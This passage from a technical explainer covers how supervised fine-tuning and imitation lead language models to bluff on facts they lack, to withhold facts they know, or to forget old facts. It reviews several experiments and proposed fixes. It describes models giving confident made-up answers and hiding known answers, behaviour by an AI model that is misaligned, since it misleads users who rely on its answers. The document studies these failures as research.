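$$R\,H\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}, \qquad \text{and the new one to} \qquad R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

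The earlier analysis starts from a limit on the average error rate per step and assumes that each error can ruin the rest of the task. The new one puts a limit on the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the task. This is possible because the SFT loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the steps, so a copy with a low loss reproduces entire recordings and doesn't need to learn how to recover from departures.

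For an answer marked right or wrong at the end, $R$ is 1 and the shortfall doesn't depend on length. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals the number of steps, $H$, and the shortfall grows linearly with $H$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

The new bound assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, that the copy uses the same parameters at every step, and that one of the candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly. A small model that imitates a large one usually cannot match it exactly. The bound describes how the required number of demonstrations changes with length, but it is far too loose to estimate how many a real model needs. For the model with a billion 16-bit parameters in the previous section, $\log|\Pi|$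 is about 11 billion, so the formula guarantees nothing until there are more demonstrations than that.

Real language models have trouble recovering from mistakes. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) examines OLMo2-1B, a small open model, late in its RL training on grade-school math. About 7 percent of its attempts contained phrases typical of failure, such as "Let's recheck". These attempts succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the rest. Part of this gap is expected because a model is more likely to recheck when something has gone wrong. But further training to predict the text of passages retrieved with these phrases made the model use them more often and succeed more often after using them. Before this training, the model had apparently learned to write the phrases but not what should follow them.

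*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports a more basic failure in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When a tool call returned an error, the model became more likely to repeat the call, with the odds of each token rising by a factor of about 2.8. Most of the effect came from having the text of the failed call in the model's context. Much larger models may not behave this way.

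### Letting the teacher correct the student's text

On-policy distillation supplies the missing bad examples by having the student model write the answers itself. For each token, a teacher model gives its own probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. If the student has already written a wrong intermediate result, the teacher's probabilities show how the teacher would continue from there. The method needs no judge and gives feedback on every token, but the student is still imitating the teacher, so it can learn the teacher's consistent mistakes.

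Sriraman and colleagues prove that having the student write and the teacher respond avoids the exponential growth in data that they found for recordings of a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes. The data required then grows at most in proportion to $H^2/(1-\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is again the teacher's error rate per step. At an error rate of 1 percent, the factor $1/(1-\eta)^2$ is only about 1.02, however long the task.

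The improvement comes from keeping the teacher's errors out of the text. In a recording, every later step builds on the teacher's earlier mistakes. When the student writes the text, a teacher's error affects its advice on only one token, and later advice can outweigh it.

The researchers tested this on sums of 31 numbers, with the intermediate results written out. At each token, the teacher had a 20 percent chance of making its first error, after which it wrote only random tokens. The student learned nothing from this teacher through SFT, or through standard on-policy distillation even after more than a million interactions. A variant called NAIL, in which the student always writes its most likely token, reached perfect accuracy. With an error-free teacher, most methods worked, and the student learned fastest through SFT.

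They also had a Gemma model with 270 million parameters learn grade-school math from one with a billion. At a temperature of 1, the teacher solved about 60 percent of the test problems, and all the on-policy methods did substantially better than SFT. At a temperature of 4, the teacher solved none, and the student learned only with one version of NAIL. A teacher that is always wrong is an extreme case, so the result at temperature 1 is probably more relevant to practice. That result also fits the suspicion that SFT struggles when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, since the student was much smaller than the teacher.

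### Unreliable judges and untried answers

Scores help only as far as the judge is right. If the judge accepted "Sydney" along with the two correct answers, every advantage would be zero and the error would remain. If it accepted only "Sydney", the average changes would flip sign, to −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06. Even a program that checks final answers perfectly can reward bad reasoning, as with the flawed steps in Setlur and colleagues' experiment. Someone also has to decide what score "I don't know" should get.

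RL also cannot reward an answer that the model never gives. If the right answer has a probability of 0.001, a group of 16 attempts contains it only about 1.6 percent of the time. SFT can cause this problem. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, study a copy that chooses each action as often as it appears in the demonstrations. If a demonstrator has two good options but the recordings show only the first, the copy never tries the second. They prove that in some tasks with too few demonstrations, at least half the time the copy never tries an action it needs. When that happens, no amount of RL on its own attempts will bring it close to the demonstrator's level.

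They propose that the copy should allow for actions the demonstrator might have taken but wasn't recorded taking. Suppose the recordings show the first option twice and the second never. If all preferences between the two were equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule gives the second option a probability of 1/4. With 98 recordings of the first option and still none of the second, that falls to 1/100. The copy therefore experiments where it has little data and imitates closely where it has a lot. In tests with simulated and real robots, RL worked better from this starting point than from an ordinary copy.

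A language model gives every answer some probability, so the right answer is at worst too rare to find. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much RL can do when good answers are merely uncommon. Its model repairs images that do not match their descriptions. Early in RL, 23 percent of attempts succeeded, but at least one of 16 attempts succeeded for 78 percent of the faulty images. Late in training, these figures were 70 and 97 percent. The success rate of individual attempts rose much more, which suggests that RL mostly made the model more likely to produce repairs it could already make.

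RL can sometimes teach a model to solve problems it previously failed, because improvement on one problem can carry over to another. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. After two passes through the training data, the model could solve some of them. By the twentieth pass, it could no longer solve some of these, nor some others that it could solve before training.

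## Why copying answers to unknown questions teaches a model to bluff

Even a demonstrator who never makes a mistake can teach a model to make facts up if the answers depend on facts the model lacks, as John Schulman argued in his Berkeley lecture.

### The Han Solo example

According to The Decoder, Schulman described a language model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, built from the facts in its pre-training data. SFT then teaches the model a function that uses this graph to produce answers. For example, a demonstration might pair a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already holds this fact learns nothing new about films, but it learns to answer questions with facts it has stored.

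In another demonstration, the demonstrator correctly answers "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a *Star Wars* character. If the film never came up in pre-training, the model has no knowledge of it to recall, but training still makes the model more likely to answer "Solo".

Goldberg sees two possible outcomes. The model may memorize the pair, which is harmless but of little use, because developers also want it to answer questions outside the training set. Or it may learn a more general habit that also makes "Solo" more likely, such as giving a title that would suit a film about Han Solo. It would then invent a title when asked about another film it doesn't know.

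The unknown fact also gets the larger update, because SFT pushes hardest on the tokens the model least expected.

The opposite error is possible as well. A demonstrator who doesn't know the film may write "I don't know", and a model that does know it then learns to withhold what it knows. Schulman warned that training on wrong answers can have this effect too. What a demonstration teaches therefore depends on what the model already knows:

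| | Demonstrator gives the right answer | Demonstrator says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model holds the fact | Report what it knows | Withhold what it knows |
| Model lacks the fact | Memorize the pair, or produce a plausible answer | Admit that it doesn't know |

The people who write demonstrations usually can't tell which row applies, because they don't know which facts a particular model holds. Schulman saw the same problem in training on answers written by another model. He predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to make up more facts. Goldberg adds that the small model may copy ChatGPT's refusals, including on questions where the small model knows the answer and ChatGPT did not.

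Filters like LLM-jp's, which kept only answers with full marks, don't solve this, because a correct answer can still rest on a fact the student lacks. Training on the student's own correct attempts is safer, but some of those may be lucky guesses. If a question has 50 equally plausible answers and the student guesses 64 times, the chance that at least one guess is right is $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or about 73 percent.

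### A test with 100 questions

Suppose a model is trained on demonstrations that always give a specific answer, and is then asked 100 new questions. It can answer 60 of them correctly. For each of the other 40, it can narrow the possibilities to 50 equally plausible answers, one of which is right. If it gives a specific answer to every question, as the demonstrations did, it will get the 60 right and average 40/50 = 0.8 correct answers across the other 40.

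| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that always answers | 60.8 | 39.2 | 0 |
| Copy that abstains on a random tenth of questions | 54.7 | 35.3 | 10 |
| Model that answers only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The copy gives about 39 wrong answers, in the same confident style as its right ones. In the second row, demonstrators sometimes write "I don't know", but their gaps in knowledge are unrelated to the model's. The copy can then end up abstaining as often as they do, and on average six of its ten abstentions are on questions it could have answered.

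Lowering the temperature doesn't help here, because the errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge, not from disagreement among the demonstrators. If 50 answers are equally likely, always choosing the same one is right no more often than choosing at random.

The copy doesn't learn to abstain by itself because the demonstrator always gave a specific answer, so any probability on "I don't know" adds to the loss. On an unknown question, spreading the probability evenly over the 50 candidates gives an average loss of $\ln 50 \approx 3.91$. If the model instead gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.9 and divided the rest evenly, each candidate would have a probability of 0.002 and the loss would be about 6.21.

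In one sense, this model is perfectly calibrated, because it gives each candidate a probability of 2 percent and each is right 2 percent of the time. But a user sees only the sampled answer, which looks as certain as one the model gives a high probability.

### Guessing what the demonstrator knew

AI safety researchers described the problem in more general terms in 2021. Let $h$ stand for information the demonstrator had and the model lacks, and let $x$ be the answer. A model that imitates perfectly gives the answer the probability

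$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from $P(x)$ gives the same results as drawing a value of $h$ according to its probability and then answering as the demonstrator would have with that information. In effect, the copy guesses the missing information and then acts as if it had seen it. In the film example, $h$ is the title, and $P(x \mid h)$ describes how someone who knows the title would answer.

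A demonstrator may also have read a web page that isn't in the prompt, or be better than the model at mental arithmetic. Someone who can do a sum in their head won't use a calculator, so a model trained to copy them won't either, even if it gets the sum wrong.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, had already studied this problem for agents that learn to navigate from a teacher with a complete map. They prove that the best imitator follows the average of what the teacher would do in the situations the student can't tell apart. They call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap.

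One of their examples has several doors. The first requires a long code and is worth 1 point. The others open without a code. One of them is worth 2 points and the rest are worth -2, and the good door changes every time. A teacher who knows the good door opens it immediately. A model that imitates the teacher without knowing the good door opens one of the doors without a code at random. With four doors in total, it loses 2/3 of a point on average, and with ten it loses about 1.6 points. Entering the code would always earn 1 point, but the teacher never needs to do that, so the demonstrations never show it.

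Admitting ignorance or looking something up is like the door with the code, in that an expert demonstrator rarely has to do it. Weihs and colleagues add that RL may not fix the imitator afterward, because the imitator would almost never enter a long code correctly by chance. Goldberg sees a similar difficulty with "I don't know", because a model may never write it.

A more recent version of this result covers self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the best student matches the teacher's average over the hidden information. It also shows that even this student has a remaining loss, equal to the information the teacher's choices carry about what the student can't see. For a question with 50 equally likely answers, this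 loss is again $\ln 50$.

The title of the Han Solo film, like other facts about the world, is the same in every conversation, so a model can eventually learn it from demonstrations. No amount of training reveals the good door, because it changes each time. The formula therefore applies most directly to information specific to one conversation and to facts that no demonstration covers.

### When the model takes its own guess as evidence

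A guess can also mislead the model about what comes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained to copy the expert doesn't know this, so it picks a box at random. But in the expert's recordings the opened box always contains the prize, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is still one half.

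They call this a self-delusion. The expert knew where the prize was, so the expert's choice is evidence of its location. The copy wrongly predicts as if its own choice were evidence too.

Another of their examples shows that the error can persist despite contrary evidence. A slot machine has five arms. One pays out 75 percent of the time and the others pay out 25 percent of the time. An expert picks the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. Suppose a copy tries arm 3 and wins nothing. If arm 3 were the best, an expert would pick it and lose with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If another arm were the best, the probability would be 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. A copy that treats its choice as an expert's therefore assigns arm 3 a higher probability of being the best after the loss than before.

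In two of three sample runs, the copy mostly kept playing a wrong arm. When the researchers made it stop treating its own choices as evidence and learn only from the payouts, it found the best arm in all three runs.

When a model guesses in a written answer, it then continues from that guess. Suppose it has just stated that the Han Solo film is called *The Smuggler*. Titles stated that way in its demonstrations were always correct, so the model is likely to go on to give a plot and release date that fit the title. According to The Decoder, Schulman also listed continuing an earlier mistake among the causes of made-up facts.

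Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt already reveals most of the hidden information. Otherwise, they show that recordings alone are generally not enough to remove the delusion. The delusion goes away if an expert responds to the copy's own choices during training, much as the teacher does in on-policy distillation. But the copy still lacks the expert's information, so it can guess wrong.

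### Whether a model can tell what it knows

A model can only learn to answer known questions and decline unknown ones if it has some internal signal that separates them. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found early evidence of one. Models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true, with encouraging results across a range of tasks. Models trained to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one also did well, and this ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, although their estimates there were less well calibrated.

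Later work found such a signal inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many components, to look for components that were active for only one of the two groups.

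They found some components that worked for all four types of entity. One was active for unknown names, including an invented Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". Strengthening it in the chat version of the smallest model made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing it made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but strengthening the component for known names made it invent details about him. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

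The researchers had found these components in the base model, so the signal existed before SFT. Gemma's developers had included demonstrations that encourage refusals, which could teach the chat model to use the signal. If every demonstration gives an answer, none links the signal to abstaining, and those about unknown entities teach the model to answer despite it.

However, a model can recognize a name without having learned a particular fact about that person or character. In the Han Solo question, for example, a model could have learned a lot about the character but not about the film. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the internal features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore make up a paper by a researcher whose name it recognizes.

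*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the mechanism for recognizing an entity seems to be separate from the ones that retrieve facts about it. A model could then judge what it knows without examining its own knowledge. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related finding that models predicted their own settings, such as temperature, no more accurately than another model's. A model's sense of what it knows may therefore be partly an estimate of how well known something is in general. This estimate can still be useful because models tend to know more about famous things, but it will fail on obscure facts about famous people.

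A signal inside the model may also fail to affect its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, scored 0.964 out of 1 on the smallest model, while that model's own forced choices were right half the time, no better than chance. The task tests logic rather than knowledge of facts, but the result shows that a model's answers can leave out information its internal state contains.

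### Whether the habit spreads to new questions

Goldberg's argument also assumes that the model learns a general habit rather than just memorizing the pairs. Experiments on mathematical reasoning show that something similar can happen when a teacher has seen the solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. They counted uses of ten words that tend to signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

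The model used these words about 183 times per response without help, and about 9 times with the full solution in the prompt. The responses with the solution were also much shorter, but the words' rate still fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

The researchers then trained the model on 800 correct responses of each kind and tested it on other problems without solutions:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
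|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| 800 responses written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| 800 responses written with the solution | 20.2% | 65.5% |

All the training responses were correct, but those written with access to the solution taught the model to reason as if it had seen the solution too. The damage extended to new problems, so the model had not just memorized the responses.

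The shorter responses may account for part of the drop, because they contain less reasoning for the model to copy. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) removes the hidden solution and changes only the instructions. Models solved problems after being told not to express doubt, then trained on 800 of their own correct responses. On AIME 2024, the same 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50 to 30 percent, and a 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 80 to 43 percent. The contest is short, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but all five models in the experiment did worse.

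Hidden information doesn't always do harm. Kim and colleagues cite chemistry results in which a similar method shortened responses and raised scores. They suggest that confident reasoning works when training covers a narrow range of tasks and fails when new problems differ from those in training. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, notes that the same information can harm models that reason at length and help ordinary instruction-tuned ones.

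Hossain and colleagues measured where the hidden solution helps most. They cut off a small model's attempts partway and had it continue with or without the solution. The solution raised the success rate from 37 to 77 percent on attempts that had originally ended without a correct answer, but only from 95 to 99 percent on those that had ended correctly.

They then trained students only on attempts that had reached the right answer, where the teacher's advantage was small. This raised average scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points across three model sizes. Standard self-distillation raised them by 3.05 points for the smallest model but only 0.14 for the largest. This suggests that imitation works better where the student could have succeeded without the hidden information.

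The experiments used math problems, which a model can sometimes solve by working longer, but reasoning can't reveal the title of a film the model has never encountered. The results therefore make it plausible that a habit of bluffing would spread, but the experiments didn't test this on factual questions.

Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that SFT usually changes all of a model's parameters, so it can add the missing fact, just as pre-training does. This is true for the trained question, where "Solo" becomes more likely. But it doesn't help with unknown questions outside the training set, which are the ones Goldberg worries about.

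The habit of guessing may begin in pre-training. A base model that has to complete "The spin-off film about Han Solo is called" will also produce a plausible title, even if it doesn't know the real one. SFT may then carry this habit over into the assistant's answers and strengthen it by never showing the model examples of admitting that it doesn't know.

Another reader pointed to the InstructGPT results, in which models trained only with SFT made up facts less often than base models or models trained further with RL. A third reader replied that the advantage over RL appeared only in the largest model. The results covered tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should come from a text the user provides. They don't contradict Goldberg's argument, which is about questions a model has to answer from its own knowledge.

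### Why "lying" is misleading

Goldberg writes that supervised training "teaches the model to lie", sometimes putting "lie" in quotation marks. One reader asked how this was possible when all the training answers are true. The question is reasonable, because a lie is normally a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive someone.

Nothing in the Han Solo example fits that description. The demonstrator is honest, the demonstrated answer is correct, and the model has no true title to hide. When it later invents a title for another film, it produces a likely answer in the learned style, which is occasionally right. "Bluffing" is a better word, as long as it implies no intent, because the model's confidence is unsupported.

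Whether a model is lying or bluffing affects what a probe can detect. If a model were lying about a film, its internal state should contain the right title, and a probe might find it. A bluffing model doesn't have the right title, so a probe can at most detect a sign that the model doesn't know. Ferrando and colleagues' component for unknown names is one such sign, but it marks an unfamiliar name and doesn't show that any particular claim is false.

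A model trained to copy a demonstrator who honestly wrote "I don't know" may learn to give that answer even when it has the fact. This looks more like lying, because the model is withholding information.

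## Experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

If the bluffing argument is right, demonstrations that rely on facts the model does not know should cause harm that other demonstrations do not. To test this, researchers find out what a base model knows, then change only how the training data treats the facts it does not know. They have found two separate effects. Models lose facts they used to know, and they bluff by answering unfamiliar questions the way their training data answered unfamiliar questions.

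### Sorting questions by what a model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. Their questions came from Wikidata and had short answers, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each of which included four solved examples of the same kind. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. These 170 answers determined the category:

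| Category | Most probable answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | None right | Some right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

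The correct answer to the last question is Hubbard County. The model's guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, so it identified the kind of answer needed, a place, but not the correct one.

The sorting is slightly too strict, because it counts a right answer in different words as wrong. When the researchers examined 100 answers that did not match the recorded one, 90 were wrong. The results after fine-tuning also supported the unknown category, since no model answered more than 3.2 percent of the unknown test questions correctly.

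Each training set contained 6,142 questions with the same mix of question types, and the share of unknown questions ranged from 0% to 100%. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

### Slow learning, then a loss of accuracy

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown questions from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned every training answer, and its accuracy had fallen more when more of the training questions were unknown. When half were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

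A simple formula described the results well. If $N_k$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of known and unknown training answers the model has learned so far, and $N$ is the size of the training set, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_k}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_u}{N}$$

With a half-unknown training set, learning all the unknown answers should cost 8.3/2, or about 4.2 points. This matches the observed fall.

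Training on unknown questions alone even made the model lose facts it had known well. It answered 95.6 percent of the highly known test questions at its best point, but only 55.8 percent after 50 passes. Training on maybe-known questions gave higher overall accuracy than training on highly known ones (43.6 percent versus 40.5 percent), because it made the model better at recalling facts it was less sure of.

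The harm also spread to other types of question. Training on the locations of unknown places, for example, could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. For question types absent from the training data, the formula's two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0, so both the benefit and the harm were less than half as large as for the types it was trained on. Gekhman and colleagues see the spread as a sign that the model had learned, as a general behavior, to give answers that its knowledge does not support.

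That is close to what Goldberg predicted, but accuracy scores can't confirm it. When a model gets a question wrong after fine-tuning that it knew the answer to before, it may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact and answer differently. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucination and leave separating them to later research. Accuracy on the unknown test questions doesn't help either, because every model got nearly all of them wrong.

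One more experiment does show how the models treated questions they could not answer. The researchers took the half-unknown training set and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". From the reported percentages, the results for every 100 test questions were:

| Answers to unknown training questions | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Best point | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
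| Correct answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Best point | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the best point, the model trained with the new labels gave about 7 fewer right answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones. Longer training also did less damage, since accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8 percent. These results come from one model giving short answers, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a chat assistant.

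### The answer a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied directly how models respond when they don't know. Their explanation starts from the slow learning of unknown facts. Nothing the model learned in pre-training connects an unfamiliar question to its answer, so learning each pair separately is difficult. The model can still lower its loss by learning a single distribution of answers for all unfamiliar questions, which they call a "blind guess":

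$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the demonstrated answer to question $i$, or the scoring rule in RL. In SFT, the best blind guess is the mix of demonstrated answers to the unfamiliar examples, for the same reason that a model that imitates several demonstrators matches their average. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix for any unfamiliar new question.

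In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on two different training sets from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In the first set, the correct letters were spread evenly. In the second, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but the correct letter for unfamiliar ones was always B or C. Both resulting models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved toward an even split between the four letters, and the second's toward half B and half C. The second model can only have picked up this preference from its unfamiliar training examples.

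The next test used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. The researchers trained three models:

- The first learned the correct answer to every question.
- The second learned the correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones.
- The third learned "I don't know" equally often, but for questions chosen at random.

On unfamiliar test questions, the first model mostly gave wrong answers and the second increasingly said "I don't know". The third model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The number of abstentions in the training data therefore matters less than which questions they answer.

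Models trained with RL followed the same pattern. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. In the second version, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60 percent. As questions became less familiar, models guessed in the first version and abstained in the second.

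These experiments are the most direct evidence for the bluffing argument, because they measure responses to questions the model can't answer. The SFT and RL results on TriviaQA also held for Mistral 7B, another small open model. But the formula simplifies the blind guess by making it independent of the question. A model that knows nothing about Benedict can still infer that the answer should be a place. With written answers, bluffing probably means giving an answer that fits the question, which is harder to notice than a preference for B or C. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't cover questions the model knows a little about.

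### Facts the model forgets

In a later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) instead explain the loss of accuracy as forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown questions, and tested it on other highly known ones.

Accuracy on the test questions rose to 93 percent in the first one or two passes, while the model learned the question-and-answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. In a control run without unknown facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8 percent, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the loss. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended at 85 to 86 percent, compared with 95 to 97 percent in their control runs.

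Accuracy fell more on less secure facts. In the smallest model, it fell from about 64 to 43 percent on maybe-known questions. But on weakly known questions, training with unknown facts left accuracy at about 14 percent, close to where it started, while training only on highly known facts cut it to 4 or 5 percent. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice with easily recalled facts makes the model worse at recalling difficult ones. If so, removing every unknown fact from the training data can also reduce accuracy on difficult facts.

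To find out why models forget, the researchers taught them invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The number of facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in both conditions.

At a million facts, accuracy on real places the model had known fell by 39 points with realistic names. With identifiers, it never fell by more than about 4 points. Whether the countries were real or invented made little difference. If the model had been running out of capacity for new facts, the identifiers should have caused a similar drop.

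The researchers then replaced one or two tokens in each realistic name with pieces of identifiers and trained on 10,000 facts of each kind. They also measured how similar the base model's internal representations of the invented places were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Points of accuracy lost |
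|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

### How a new fact disturbs an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern by treating the model's memory as one large matrix $W$. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a vector $k_x$, and each answer $y$, such as Italy, has a vector $u_y$. The matrix is a sum with one term for each stored fact, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is

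$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x, \qquad W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

Suppose one training step teaches it that a new subject $j$ has the answer $a$. For an old subject $h$, the score of any answer $y$ then changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u \rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. The first part depends on the answers, and the last part is the similarity between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two places similarly. If this happens often enough, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". If the fact is instead about a random identifier, the first part is just as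 large, but the identifier's similarity to Milan is small, so the score of "Greece" for Milan rises only a little.

With many new facts, the pushes go in different directions and partly cancel, but their combined spread still grows. The chance of forgetting the fact about $h$ is roughly

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j} \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2$$

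The function $g$ decreases as its argument increases, $m_h$ is the right answer's margin over the runner-up, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors. Forgetting should increase with the number of new facts and their similarity to old ones, and decrease with the model's confidence. This would explain why the model forgot maybe-known facts more than highly known ones.

However, the formula does not fit all the results, at least with the similarities in the table. For a million identifiers, $S_h$ would average at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 realistic names, it can't exceed 10,000, because no similarity is greater than 1. The million identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they lowered the score by about 4 points, while the 10,000 names lowered it by 10.3.

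Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and use it only to predict which condition causes more forgetting, but here it predicts the wrong order. This may be because the model represents all text somewhat similarly, and this shared part has no effect on recall. The identifiers' true overlap with real cities would then be much smaller than 0.45. The experiment with partly replaced names still supports the basic idea that similarity leads to forgetting, whatever the exact formula is.

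### Two ways to reduce forgetting

The first repair is a form of self-distillation. Earlier experiments under that name gave the teacher copy a solution that the student could not see, but here the copy has no extra information. The researchers train the model for one pass on known facts and save a frozen copy. They then train on known and unknown facts together, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

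The first term is the usual SFT loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frozen copy's token probabilities and the model's own, which penalizes the model for moving away from the copy's predictions. The constant $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strong the penalty is.

The second repair is to freeze part of the model. Attention layers pass information between tokens, while earlier research links feed-forward layers more closely to stored facts. The researchers trained one type of layer at a time and froze the rest of the model.

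| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary SFT without unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation is the only method in the table that adds new facts and keeps most of the old ones. Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model learns almost no new ones, which is acceptable when a developer just wants to teach a format. The paper is inconsistent about this method. According to one passage, training the attention layers in full does not prevent forgetting, and developers have to train only one component of them. But the paper reports 93.1 percent accuracy for training all the components together and between 90.1 and 92.7 percent for training single ones.

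Methods that limit how much the model's parameters change worked less well, with accuracy on old facts between 78 and 84 percent. Self-distillation instead penalizes changes in the model's predictions, and the most probable predictions seem to matter most. Applying the penalty to only the 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

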